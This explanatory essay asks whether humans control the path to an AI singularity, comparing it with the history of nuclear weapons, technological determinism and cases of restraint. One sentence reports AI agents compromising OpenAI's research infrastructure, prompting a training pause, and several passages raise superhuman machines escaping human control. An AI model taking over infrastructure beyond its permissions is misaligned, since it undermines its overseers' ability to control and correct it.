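# Is the singularity in human hands? Choice, restraint and timing in AI compared with nuclear weapons

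## What it would mean for the singularity to be in human hands

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves or their successors so fast that humans can no longer predict or direct events. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965, and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term in 1993. For decades, the idea was discussed mostly in science fiction and among a small circle of researchers. It is now a practical matter, because AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones and publish figures on how much of the work those models do.

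People who take the prospect of a singularity seriously disagree about whether anyone can still prevent, delay or shape it. Much of the argument draws on history, above all the history of nuclear weapons, which are probably the best-documented case of governments deliberately building something that could destroy them and then having to decide how much of it to allow.

### Three questions in one

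"Is it in human hands?" can mean three things, and an answer to one settles little about the others.

Saying the singularity is in human hands can mean that people can choose whether to build the technology at all. Sweden ran a nuclear weapons programme after 1945 and came close enough to a bomb to have a real choice, but it let the programme lapse and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Swedes could make that choice only for their own country, because the bomb had already existed since 1945.

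If the singularity is in human hands, that can mean people control when capabilities arrive and in what order. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945, while the first nuclear power station to feed a public grid, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, started up in 1954. A reactor can run on fuel far too dilute for a bomb, so nuclear power could conceivably have come before the bomb, but wartime governments paid for the bomb first.

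It can also mean that people decide what the technology does once it exists. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by a group of Chicago scientists on the bomb project, urged the US government to demonstrate the weapon before using it on a city. The government bombed two cities without a demonstration. People made that decision, but not the people who had done the physics. Control can also be real but very narrow. Bess (2022) recounts in *Planet in Peril* that four people at the first atomic test held switches that could stop the firing. The last switch belonged to a 25-year-old chemist, Donald Hornig, who could have stopped that one explosion but not the development of the bomb.

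### The terms

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's argument that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. That machine could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first machine to surpass people in this way would be the last invention they need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

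Vinge accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion but doubted that superhuman machines would be docile. He describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He traces the word to John von Neumann, who used it in the 1950s for accelerating technical progress in general and did not have superhuman machines in mind.

If a singularity is defined as the point past which humans cannot direct events, only the approach to it can be in human hands. Vinge saw this, and he gives a different answer to each of the three questions. He thinks people have no say in whether it happens, because if it is possible, someone will do it, and outlawing it only gives an advantage to those who ignore the law. But he thinks they do have a say in how it begins, because "we are the initiators" and can set the initial conditions. He doesn't expect humans to decide what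 happens afterwards, any more than rabbits get to use humans as tools.

The singularity is easy to confuse with transformative AI and superintelligence. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If that change took forty years and parliaments and courts kept pace, there would be no singularity. *Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. It could also exist without a singularity if further improvement turned out to be slow, though this is harder to picture. *Recursive self-improvement*, the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, would connect them.

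The remaining terms come from the study of technology in general:

- A *dual-use technology* is a technology or piece of knowledge that serves both beneficial and harmful ends.
- *Technological determinism* is the view that forces which individual choices do not alter largely set the course of technology.
- *Contingency* is the opposite property: a different choice or accident would have led to a lastingly different outcome. "Lastingly" matters here. If some other decision in 1939 would have brought the bomb two years later into much the same world, the date was contingent and the outcome was not. Such claims rest on a *counterfactual*, an account of what would have happened if one event or decision had been different, and nobody can run the experiment.
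- *Restraint* is a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that is within reach, for a time or for good. A country that lacks the money or skill to build a bomb is not showing restraint.

Whether people believe the singularity is in human hands can affect whether it is. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, more than about the machines. It also points out that believing in the transformation creates pressure to get there first. A government that thinks the outcome is fixed has less reason to hold back, so the belief could be partly self-fulfilling.

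### Nuclear technology in brief

An atom's nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. When a neutron hits the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones, a process called fission. Fission releases millions of times more energy per atom than burning does, along with two or three neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, the result is a chain reaction.

The course of a chain reaction depends on *k*, the number of new neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. After *n* rounds, one initial fission has grown to *kⁿ*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1. If *k* is 2, it doubles each round, in the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16 that Bess uses to explain the bomb. Each round takes roughly a hundredth of a microsecond, so the eighty or so doublings needed to split a kilogram of uranium take less than a microsecond in total. The final round releases about half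 the energy.

A reactor holds *k* at 1, so each fission leads to exactly one more and the fuel gives off steady heat. Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons, and they have time to adjust the rods because a small share of the neutrons emerges seconds late. A bomb must raise *k* well above 1 suddenly, by slamming its material together or squeezing it, and finish most of the reaction before the heat blows the material apart.

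Every nuclear weapon needs *fissile material*, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which does. The two are chemically identical, so large plants separate them by their tiny difference in weight, repeating the process thousands of times. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 percent. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and chemists can then extract it from the spent fuel. Both routes are dual-use, because an enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a reactor can produce electricity and plutonium together.

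| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find evidence of fission in Berlin; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain it within weeks |
| 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter warning President Roosevelt of a possible bomb; war begins in Europe |
| 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Project; Enrico Fermi's team runs the first reactor, in Chicago |
| 1945 | The United States tests a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July (the Trinity test) and bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August |
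| 1946 | The United States proposes international control of atomic energy at the United Nations; no agreement follows |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
| 1952 | Britain tests its first bomb; the United States tests a hydrogen device, which draws much of its energy from fusing light atoms |
| 1954 | The Obninsk power station opens |
| 1957 | The International Atomic Energy Agency begins work |
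| 1960 | France tests its first bomb |
| 1962 | The United States and the Soviet Union confront each other over missiles in Cuba |
| 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agree to stop all but underground tests |
| 1964 | China tests its first bomb |
| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| 1970 | The treaty enters into force |

### AI at the end of 2026

Very few organisations build the most capable systems. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, counted two laboratories, maybe three, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported on how far AI speeds up their own research, and their reports differ. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI completed 46 percent of the research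 tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so some of the gain may come from choosing tasks better. Success also varied widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, only the automation of some components with humans still involved. Yet by late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, as reported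 in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These reports conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's percentages count finished tasks, while Google's finding concerns the pace of the whole process, and AI can finish many more tasks before the whole process gets much faster. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, even instantaneous thinking and coding would only double its speed. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) similarly argues that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have halved the time needed to build a bomb. AI progress also needs data and compute (the computing power that specialised chips supply), so a measured doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger speed-up in the research itself.

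METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, has reported something close to that doubling. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company's recent improvement on well-defined tasks was 1.9 times its earlier rate. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares to the public.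 These are reasons to treat the figure with caution, but an acceleration of some size now looks more likely than none.

For now, people still make the large decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, states that staff set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on a model called Astra, and the computing allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Restricting one system was easy, but total activity in the affected training work barely changed, because researchers moved to other models, which made up about 85 percent of the drop. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's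 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has gone further and called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and mandatory safety rules.

Forecasts that superintelligence would arrive early have a poor record. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended. Most current forecasts address a nearer milestone, the automation of AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that the company's model, Claude, will lead its research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The data cover only a short period. Claude led under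 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August, according to an index that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Extending such a curve for another year is a guess, but cautious forecasts have also been wrong. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Even if research were fully automated, the date of superintelligence would depend on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Lambert accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff, and Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical too. Superintelligence before 2030 is now a serious possibility, but the evidence does not support a confident date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant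 abilities are also getting harder to measure, so better evidence may not arrive in time.

### Four views

Four answers recur in the debate over whether people can control the singularity. Determinists hold that physics and competition fix the course of technology, so people can at most change when something is invented and who invents it. Others reply that societies have rejected technologies within their reach and could do so again. Advocates of differential technological development want to speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones so that protection comes first. They think people can choose the order of inventions even if they cannot choose which inventions are made. A fourth group holds that control will pass to the machines themselves because a superintelligence would not be a tool under anyone's control, as Richard Loosemore objected on a mailing list around 2007 when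 Joshua Fox compared AI with the atomic bomb.

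## The view that physics and competition fix the course of technology

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend technological determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job in the economy. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone decides now. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but it still reaches the valley floor.

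### The Mechanize argument

Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could have built a telescope before someone learned to grind lenses. Strategy game players call this structure a tech tree, and Barnett and colleagues hold that people discover the real one rather than design it.

If physics and competition fix the course of technology, people working separately should keep finding the same things at about the same time, and they often do. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly the same telephone. The essay quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that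 multiple discovery was normal in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. It also gives a recent example. Nvidia's chip revenue suggests that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, cities on a grid plan, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so separate societies tend to arrive at it independently, much as squid and vertebrates separately evolved eyes that work like cameras.

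The argument so far doesn't explain why people would build everything they can, so Barnett and colleagues turn to incentives. The United States nearly gave up on nuclear power, but it could burn coal and gas instead at about the same cost. They say the "true test" is a technology without substitutes, such as nuclear weapons. Many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread, because no conventional weapon is a close substitute. They list other failed attempts at control: Catholic monarchies censored the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the US government restricted strong encryption in the 1990s.

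On this view, AI looks like an extreme case because a machine could in principle do any task. A better vacuum still needs a cleaner in the room, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. The essay argues that a country that refused AI would fall far behind, so somebody will build full automation, and the only choice left is whether to hasten it. It ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize.

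The founders stand to gain if people believe nobody can stop automation. That is a good reason to check their examples, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### How much simultaneous invention shows

Multiple discovery is not rare. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) recounts that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 150 cases in 1922 and that Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton noticed that scholars had discovered multiple discovery itself many times. Ogburn and Thomas found at least six men who claimed to have electrified the railway independently, and Kelly (2010) quotes them asking whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable given railways and electric motors. INSEAD Knowledge describes a modern dataset of 10,927 pairs of scientific papers that look like simultaneous discoveries.

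Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that such lists show multiple discovery can happen but not how often it does, because they leave out discoveries made only once. According to Potter, Clancy tentatively estimates that 2 to 3 percent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that a given invention has perhaps an 8 percent chance of being reinvented within a decade. If that rate were constant and the original inventor had never been born, the world would typically have waited about 80 years for a replacement. That is surely far too long for the most important inventions, because valuable inventions attract more searchers to begin with, and because people stop looking for something once they can buy it, so most of those who would have invented it second never do.

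The record supports fairly well the limited claim that removing one inventor usually shifts an important invention by years rather than centuries. Without Bell, Americans would have had Gray's telephone. But the lists can't show that people eventually take every path, because they contain only things that were invented. Hall and Héroult also drew on the same published chemistry. Their near-simultaneous invention shows that common conditions matter more than individual genius, but it doesn't show whether a government, or several acting together, could change those conditions.

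Many inventions appeared long after their prerequisites existed, contrary to the essay's further claim that invention follows quickly. The scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to another piece by Potter excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, notes that craftsmen of Charles Babbage's day could probably have built the mechanical calculator he designed in the 1820s, though nobody built most of it until 1991. The magazine Asterisk describes a chart of more than 1,550 historical technologies and the links between them. Later technologies do depend on earlier ones, but the order in which they appeared is often surprising. People were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass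 is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks.

Isolated societies are better evidence in one respect, because they could not copy each other, but their technologies developed along only roughly similar lines. Mesopotamians were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mesoamerica. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but had no carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. In 1519 the Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of these. Because the similarities allow for gaps of millennia, they are very weak evidence about what has to happen this century.

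A middle position fits these facts better than the essay does. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy thinks early choices and accidents have strong, lasting effects on technology, so policy can probably do a lot to change its timing, sequence and details. He still expects the major paradigms to appear eventually in some form.

A determinist can reasonably answer that the maser and the hourglass came late because hardly anyone was looking for them, whereas thousands of well-paid people are looking for better AI. That answer makes the determinist's case depend less on the technology tree and more on why people search so hard.

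### Competition as the mechanism

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a more careful theory of why. He wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, published the theory in 2015, and explained it in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

As Dafoe tells it, scholars such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner wrote about technology almost as if it had a will of its own. A later generation, the social constructivists, examined particular inventions closely and found only people with ideas and interests making decisions. They came to use "technological determinism" mainly as an accusation. Dafoe thinks that the label covers several different claims:

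- *Technological politics* is the idea that people build their political aims into physical things. The straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot.
- *Technological momentum* is the tendency of a system to become hard to change after people have sunk money and skill into it, as Americans did with cities built around the car.
- *Unintended consequences* can carry a society somewhere that nobody planned to go, with each invention bringing effects that people take years to understand.
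- *Military-economic adaptationism*, Dafoe's own theory, holds that competition for wealth and security limits which technologies and ways of living can last.

If technological momentum is the main force, whoever makes the early investments has a great deal of control over the course of technology, and later generations have much less. Under military-economic adaptationism, even the early investors have little control.

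Dafoe answers the objection that technology merely opens a door, made by opponents of determinism, by arguing that it is "military economic competition that forces us through". Most groups are free to ignore a new technology until one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger. Its neighbours must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to the adopter, so the technology spreads even if most people would rather have done without it. This can happen without conquest because leaders anticipate the danger. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash.

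Dafoe also attributes scholars' wide disagreement to the scale at which they work. Those who study single inventions tend to become constructivists, while those who study centuries tend to become determinists. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. Someone who watches ripples on a beach will correctly conclude that wind makes waves, but the Moon still drives the tides. Similarly, a historian of one workshop will see little military competition, because wars are rare in a workshop's daily life but common over five hundred years.

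Dafoe's theory improves on the Mechanize essay because it specifies a mechanism and where to look for it. But it is awkward to apply to AI, because if the decisive period lasts only a few years, it falls on the timescale at which the theory gives individuals the most influence. Dafoe seems to accept this. He left academia to advise DeepMind's leaders partly because he believes that a lot depends on the ideas and character of the people involved at pivotal moments.

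Dafoe's main historical case is Japan, whose choice to limit guns lasted only as long as stronger countries left it alone. The Tokugawa rulers, who took power in the early 1600s, brought gunmaking under central control and shut out most foreign influence. Japanese gunsmiths went on making matchlocks in small numbers, so Dafoe overstates the case when he says the country lost the technology altogether. But Japan stayed out of the European arms race for more than two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demonstrated his cannon, and within about fifteen years reformers had overthrown the old government and begun to import Western industry.

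Qing China faced similar foreign pressure and did not modernise in the same way. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, compare the two countries and argue that states differ in their ability to adopt best practices. China still fits Dafoe's theory, which predicts that a society will either adopt or lose out, because China lost wars and territory. But since the theory allows both outcomes, it can't be used to predict what a particular government will do.

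More systematic evidence gives Dafoe partial support. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined how twenty major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, spread through nearly 160 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted them faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, which is when leaders had most reason to fear their rivals. So competition does speed up adoption, but the pressure varies over time. Vested interests at home slow adoption, and by one estimate they cite, lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in diffusion. Like the lists of inventions, their data leave out technologies that never spread.

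### How fast competition would work

Dafoe's mechanism is strong when a technology gives its adopters faster growth for decades. Suppose two societies start out equal, but one adopts a new technology and grows at 5 percent a year, while the other refuses it and grows at 2 percent. After *t* years the adopter's economy is (1.05/1.02)ᵗ times as large as the other's. After 50 years it is about 4.3 times as large, so the adopter can outspend the other society several times over on weapons or anything else.

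Changing the assumptions changes the answer a lot:

| Case | Adopter's growth | Refuser's growth | Ratio after 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, immediate advantage | 5% | 2% | 4.3 |
| Small advantage | 2.1% | 2% | 1.05 |
| Slow advantage, starting after 30 years | 2%, then 5% | 2% | 1.8 |
| Shared advantage, with benefits spilling over | 5% | 4% | 1.6 |
| Both refuse | 2% | 2% | 1 |

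With the small advantage, the adopter would need nearly 1,500 years to gain the lead that the large advantage produces in 50. Societies can refuse technologies that offer so little for as long as they like. A larger society can also refuse for longer. If the refuser starts out ten times larger, the adopter needs almost 80 years to catch up, even if it grows at 5 percent a year and the refuser at 2 percent.

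The last row of the table, where both societies refuse, matters most for the argument about AI. Both are poorer than they might have been, but neither falls behind. Competition puts a society at a disadvantage only if that society holds back alone, although it also gives each side a reason to cheat on joint restraint.

Even a large economic gap doesn't always force the smaller country to change its policies. The US economy is more than ten times the size of Canada's, and Canada still runs its own affairs. Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, similarly objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so the risk of invasion has little effect on its housing policy. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a great deal in modern times, but added that warnings about falling behind a rival still influence politicians, as they do now in AI policy.

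The determinist's best reply is that AI could make differences in growth much larger. If automated research and labour let an economy grow by 30 percent a year, it would build up the same 4.3-fold lead over a 2 percent economy in about six years. Nobody has seen a large economy grow that fast, so the argument is conditional, but a government that expected such growth would have little time to wait and see. Dafoe also thinks that the dates of AI breakthroughs have been hard to bring forward or delay by much. Key ideas about training neural networks waited decades for affordable computing, and once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, somebody was likely to make them work. The large training runs of 2026, however, cost far more than a student could pay.

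### Bans, substitutes and "only delay"

The Mechanize rule about substitutes is right that people give things up more easily when they have something else that does the job. But the rule is so flexible that it can explain almost any outcome. A defender can say that the technology had no substitute if a ban fails, and can usually find a substitute if the ban holds. Human cloning seems to break the rule, but Barnett and colleagues answer that its advantages would take decades or centuries to arrive, which adds a requirement of speed. Each addition is reasonable by itself, but testing the rule would require specifying in advance how large and how quick an advantage must be, and then looking for technologies that met the standard and that people still refused.

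Nuclear weapons only partly fit the rule. Nine of more than 190 countries have them, and several others, including Sweden, could have built them but chose not to. A determinist can reply that American protection gave America's allies a substitute. That is probably right, but it means a diplomatic promise can substitute for a technology, and governments can make more such promises. The determinist has a stronger case about the weapon's existence than about its spread, because one builder is enough to bring a technology into existence.

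The essay's other failed bans are weaker evidence than they look. Censors did not stop Protestantism in northern Europe, but the authorities in Spain and Italy largely did. In the cases of Britain's export ban and the American encryption controls, one government tried to keep something from people elsewhere who wanted it. These cases are evidence that things spread despite one government's controls, but they have little bearing on what happens when all the countries able to build something agree to hold back, which is the case that matters for AI.

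Sandberg reviews a longer list of bans and reaches a fuller rule. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. AI is a mixed case under this rule, because many people want it badly but the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. Sandberg is not optimistic overall, and notes that none of the bans he studied was completely effective.

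The weakest part of the essay by Barnett and colleagues is the word "only" in their claim that banning or steering a technology "will only delay the inevitable". A delay can be very long by human standards, and Japan's lasted for about ten generations. By conceding that delay is possible, they also concede that people have some control over when AI arrives. They urge readers to speed up automation because of the cures and wealth it would bring, which makes sense only if human choices affect the date, and people who can bring the date forward can presumably also push it back.

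Even some determinists find the recommendation poorly supported. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that the way a society produces things largely determines what kind of society it is. It objects that the essay argues at length that the outcome is inevitable but gives almost no argument that it will be good. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and thinks people can influence which technologies they develop first.

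### The long run

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a version of determinism that depends on neither rivalry nor a fixed order of invention. Its Technological Completion Conjecture holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that even if today's funders neglect a line of research, general progress in instruments and understanding will one day make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

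Bostrom doesn't treat this as a certainty. It would be false if some capability were physically possible but too hard to reach even with endless effort, or if people kept doing science and still never developed something they could have. He also allows that people may not use a capability they have, and that what happens to humanity could depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and institutions, and on chance. His argument concerns the end state, which he thinks can be easier to predict than the path, just as it can be easier to predict that a traveller will have arrived after five hours than to say where she will be after one.

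Sandberg calls the conjecture a denial that path dependence matters in the long run. He notes that it can't be literally true of every machine, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts and there isn't enough time or matter to build them all, so the conjecture has to be about capabilities. His practical conclusion is the opposite of the one Barnett and colleagues reach. If some possible technologies could end civilisation, he argues, the conjecture is a reason to work together to stop it from coming true.

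If superintelligence is possible, the conjecture implies that someone will eventually be able to build it, provided that science continues. That is plausible, and probably the most defensible form of determinism. But it is compatible with superintelligence arriving in 2028 or in 2400, so it is almost no help to anyone deciding what to do now.

### Why more data may not settle it

Fisher and Severini wrote before the Mechanize essay appeared, but they describe its position well. They divide people into *transformationalists*, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and *skeptics*, who don't. Strong transformationalists consider the change certain, and weak ones consider it likely. Strong skeptics think nobody can make meaningful long-range predictions about technology, while weak skeptics make such predictions and expect slower growth. Barnett and colleagues are strong transformationalists,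 and Bostrom is a weak one.

The two camps answer three questions differently, and Fisher and Severini argue that science can't prove any of the answers. The first is whether something that isn't alive can be intelligent, and whether people could tell. The second is how much of history a forecaster should use, and how far ahead anyone can look. The third is whether innovations will come faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up. If bottlenecks multiply faster, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady. A singularity follows only if innovations pull ahead.

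Possible bottlenecks are a gap in the case for an inevitable singularity. Even if nobody can alter the tech tree, progress could be slow because improvements to AI could get harder to find. Fisher and Severini cite economists who estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, meaning that the same effort yields half as much.

They are equally critical of people who fit curves. The futurist Ray Kurzweil sees exponential growth throughout history, while his critic Theodore Modis sees S-shaped curves that level off. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 percent. Modis offered the figure only as an illustration, but the error shows how easily a smooth curve can mislead sceptics as well as enthusiasts.

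Fisher and Severini go too far when they put all three questions beyond science. The doubt about machine intelligence matters much less in practice now that companies hand research tasks to AI and use the results. The balance between innovations and bottlenecks is also becoming measurable, at least within a single company, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed is an early attempt. Such data can show how fast AI is moving under present policies, but not what would have happened under different ones. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kevin Kelly, who believes that the broad course of technology is inevitable, admits that convincing proof would require running history more than once. The determinist has a strong case over a thousand years, but a government deciding whether to license a training run has to think about the next ten, and the evidence for a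 fixed course over that period is thin.

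## The view that people can refuse a technology, and the cases that support it

Determinists build their case from technologies that were developed, but their opponents argue that people have turned down far more technologies than most histories record. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, found dozens of promising technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built, including many that seemed inevitable at the time.

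Few people who hold this view want to ban advanced AI forever. Maas calls restraint a backup strategy. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", which means making sure people could stop if the evidence called for it. It considers the case for having that option strong, and says the hard question is whether restraint would work in practice.

### What people left unbuilt

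The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", radioactive material meant to be scattered over enemy territory. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, a planned national computer network that might have become an early internet. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing.

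Maas includes many cases that aren't restraint in the sense of deciding against something within reach. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, but nobody had decided against it. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and dangerous, and long-range missiles did the same job better. Maas concedes that governments often stopped because a project looked unworkable or too costly, or because officials were fighting each other. He finds real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public opinion in only a few cases.

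Some of the refusals were temporary. The United States stopped developing its nuclear-powered cruise missile in the 1960s, but in October 2025 Russia announced that it had flown one of its own.

Maas thinks the true number of refusals is higher than his list suggests, because people remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed more than the projects that were abandoned. When a government drops a promising project, later readers also tend to assume it could never have worked. This is a fair point, but secrecy also hides failures of restraint. For almost two decades, anyone counting successes would have included the Soviet Union's promise to give up biological weapons, which it was breaking on a huge scale.

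### Restraint as ordinary behaviour

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that holding back from a technology is common. She thinks people in AI safety dismissed slowing AI down because they imagined it would take terrorism or a world government. The world pursues very few of the technologies it could, mostly because the rest are useless. If a superintelligence would probably kill whoever built it, she argues, it is useless too. People might still build one by mistake, but no deep economic force would be pushing them to.

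She then lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Weak incentives can also delay a technology that nobody objects to. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930.

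Grace also criticizes the habit, in arguments about AI, of treating any nonzero force as unlimited. People dismiss a pause as worthless if it can't last forever, and they assume a regulation would achieve nothing if it would miss one project.

Penicillin supports this view less than it seems to. Few people recognized its value in 1928, but once more did, during the Second World War, the American and British governments got it into mass production within a few years. Investors already see AI as valuable. Grace's argument about useless machines also applies only if the builders agree that the machine would probably kill them, and many don't.

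### Choosing a design and believing in fate

The academic background to this view comes from the social constructivists. Their standard example is the bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker analysed in 1984. Athletic young men in the 1870s liked the high front wheel because it was fast and daring, while women and older men thought it unsafe. The low bicycle with two equal wheels became standard only after years of disagreement about what a bicycle was for. Maas gives the similar example of the electric car, which held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then declined, partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring.

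Drago extends the argument to whole societies. He argues that a lack of draught animals doesn't explain why Mesoamericans had no carts, because people can push a wheelbarrow themselves. He adds that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He concludes that efficient solutions don't always appear, even when people have the parts.

These examples show that people have a lot of influence over which version of a technology is adopted. They are weaker evidence that people can refuse a technology altogether, since Americans chose between petrol and electric cars but would have had cars either way.

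Most scholars of technology now accept some version of the constructivist view, but most public figures talk as if technology developed on its own. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) gives the example of the American senator Bernie Sanders, who in a 2025 video called for a shorter working week and higher taxes on the rich to soften the effects of AI, but described AI itself as something arriving from outside. The article quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who doubt that technology drives history but write that "the fact that influential people believe that it does has real consequences". Its main historical example is Einstein's 1939 warning to Roosevelt, which helped start the American bomb project, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb.

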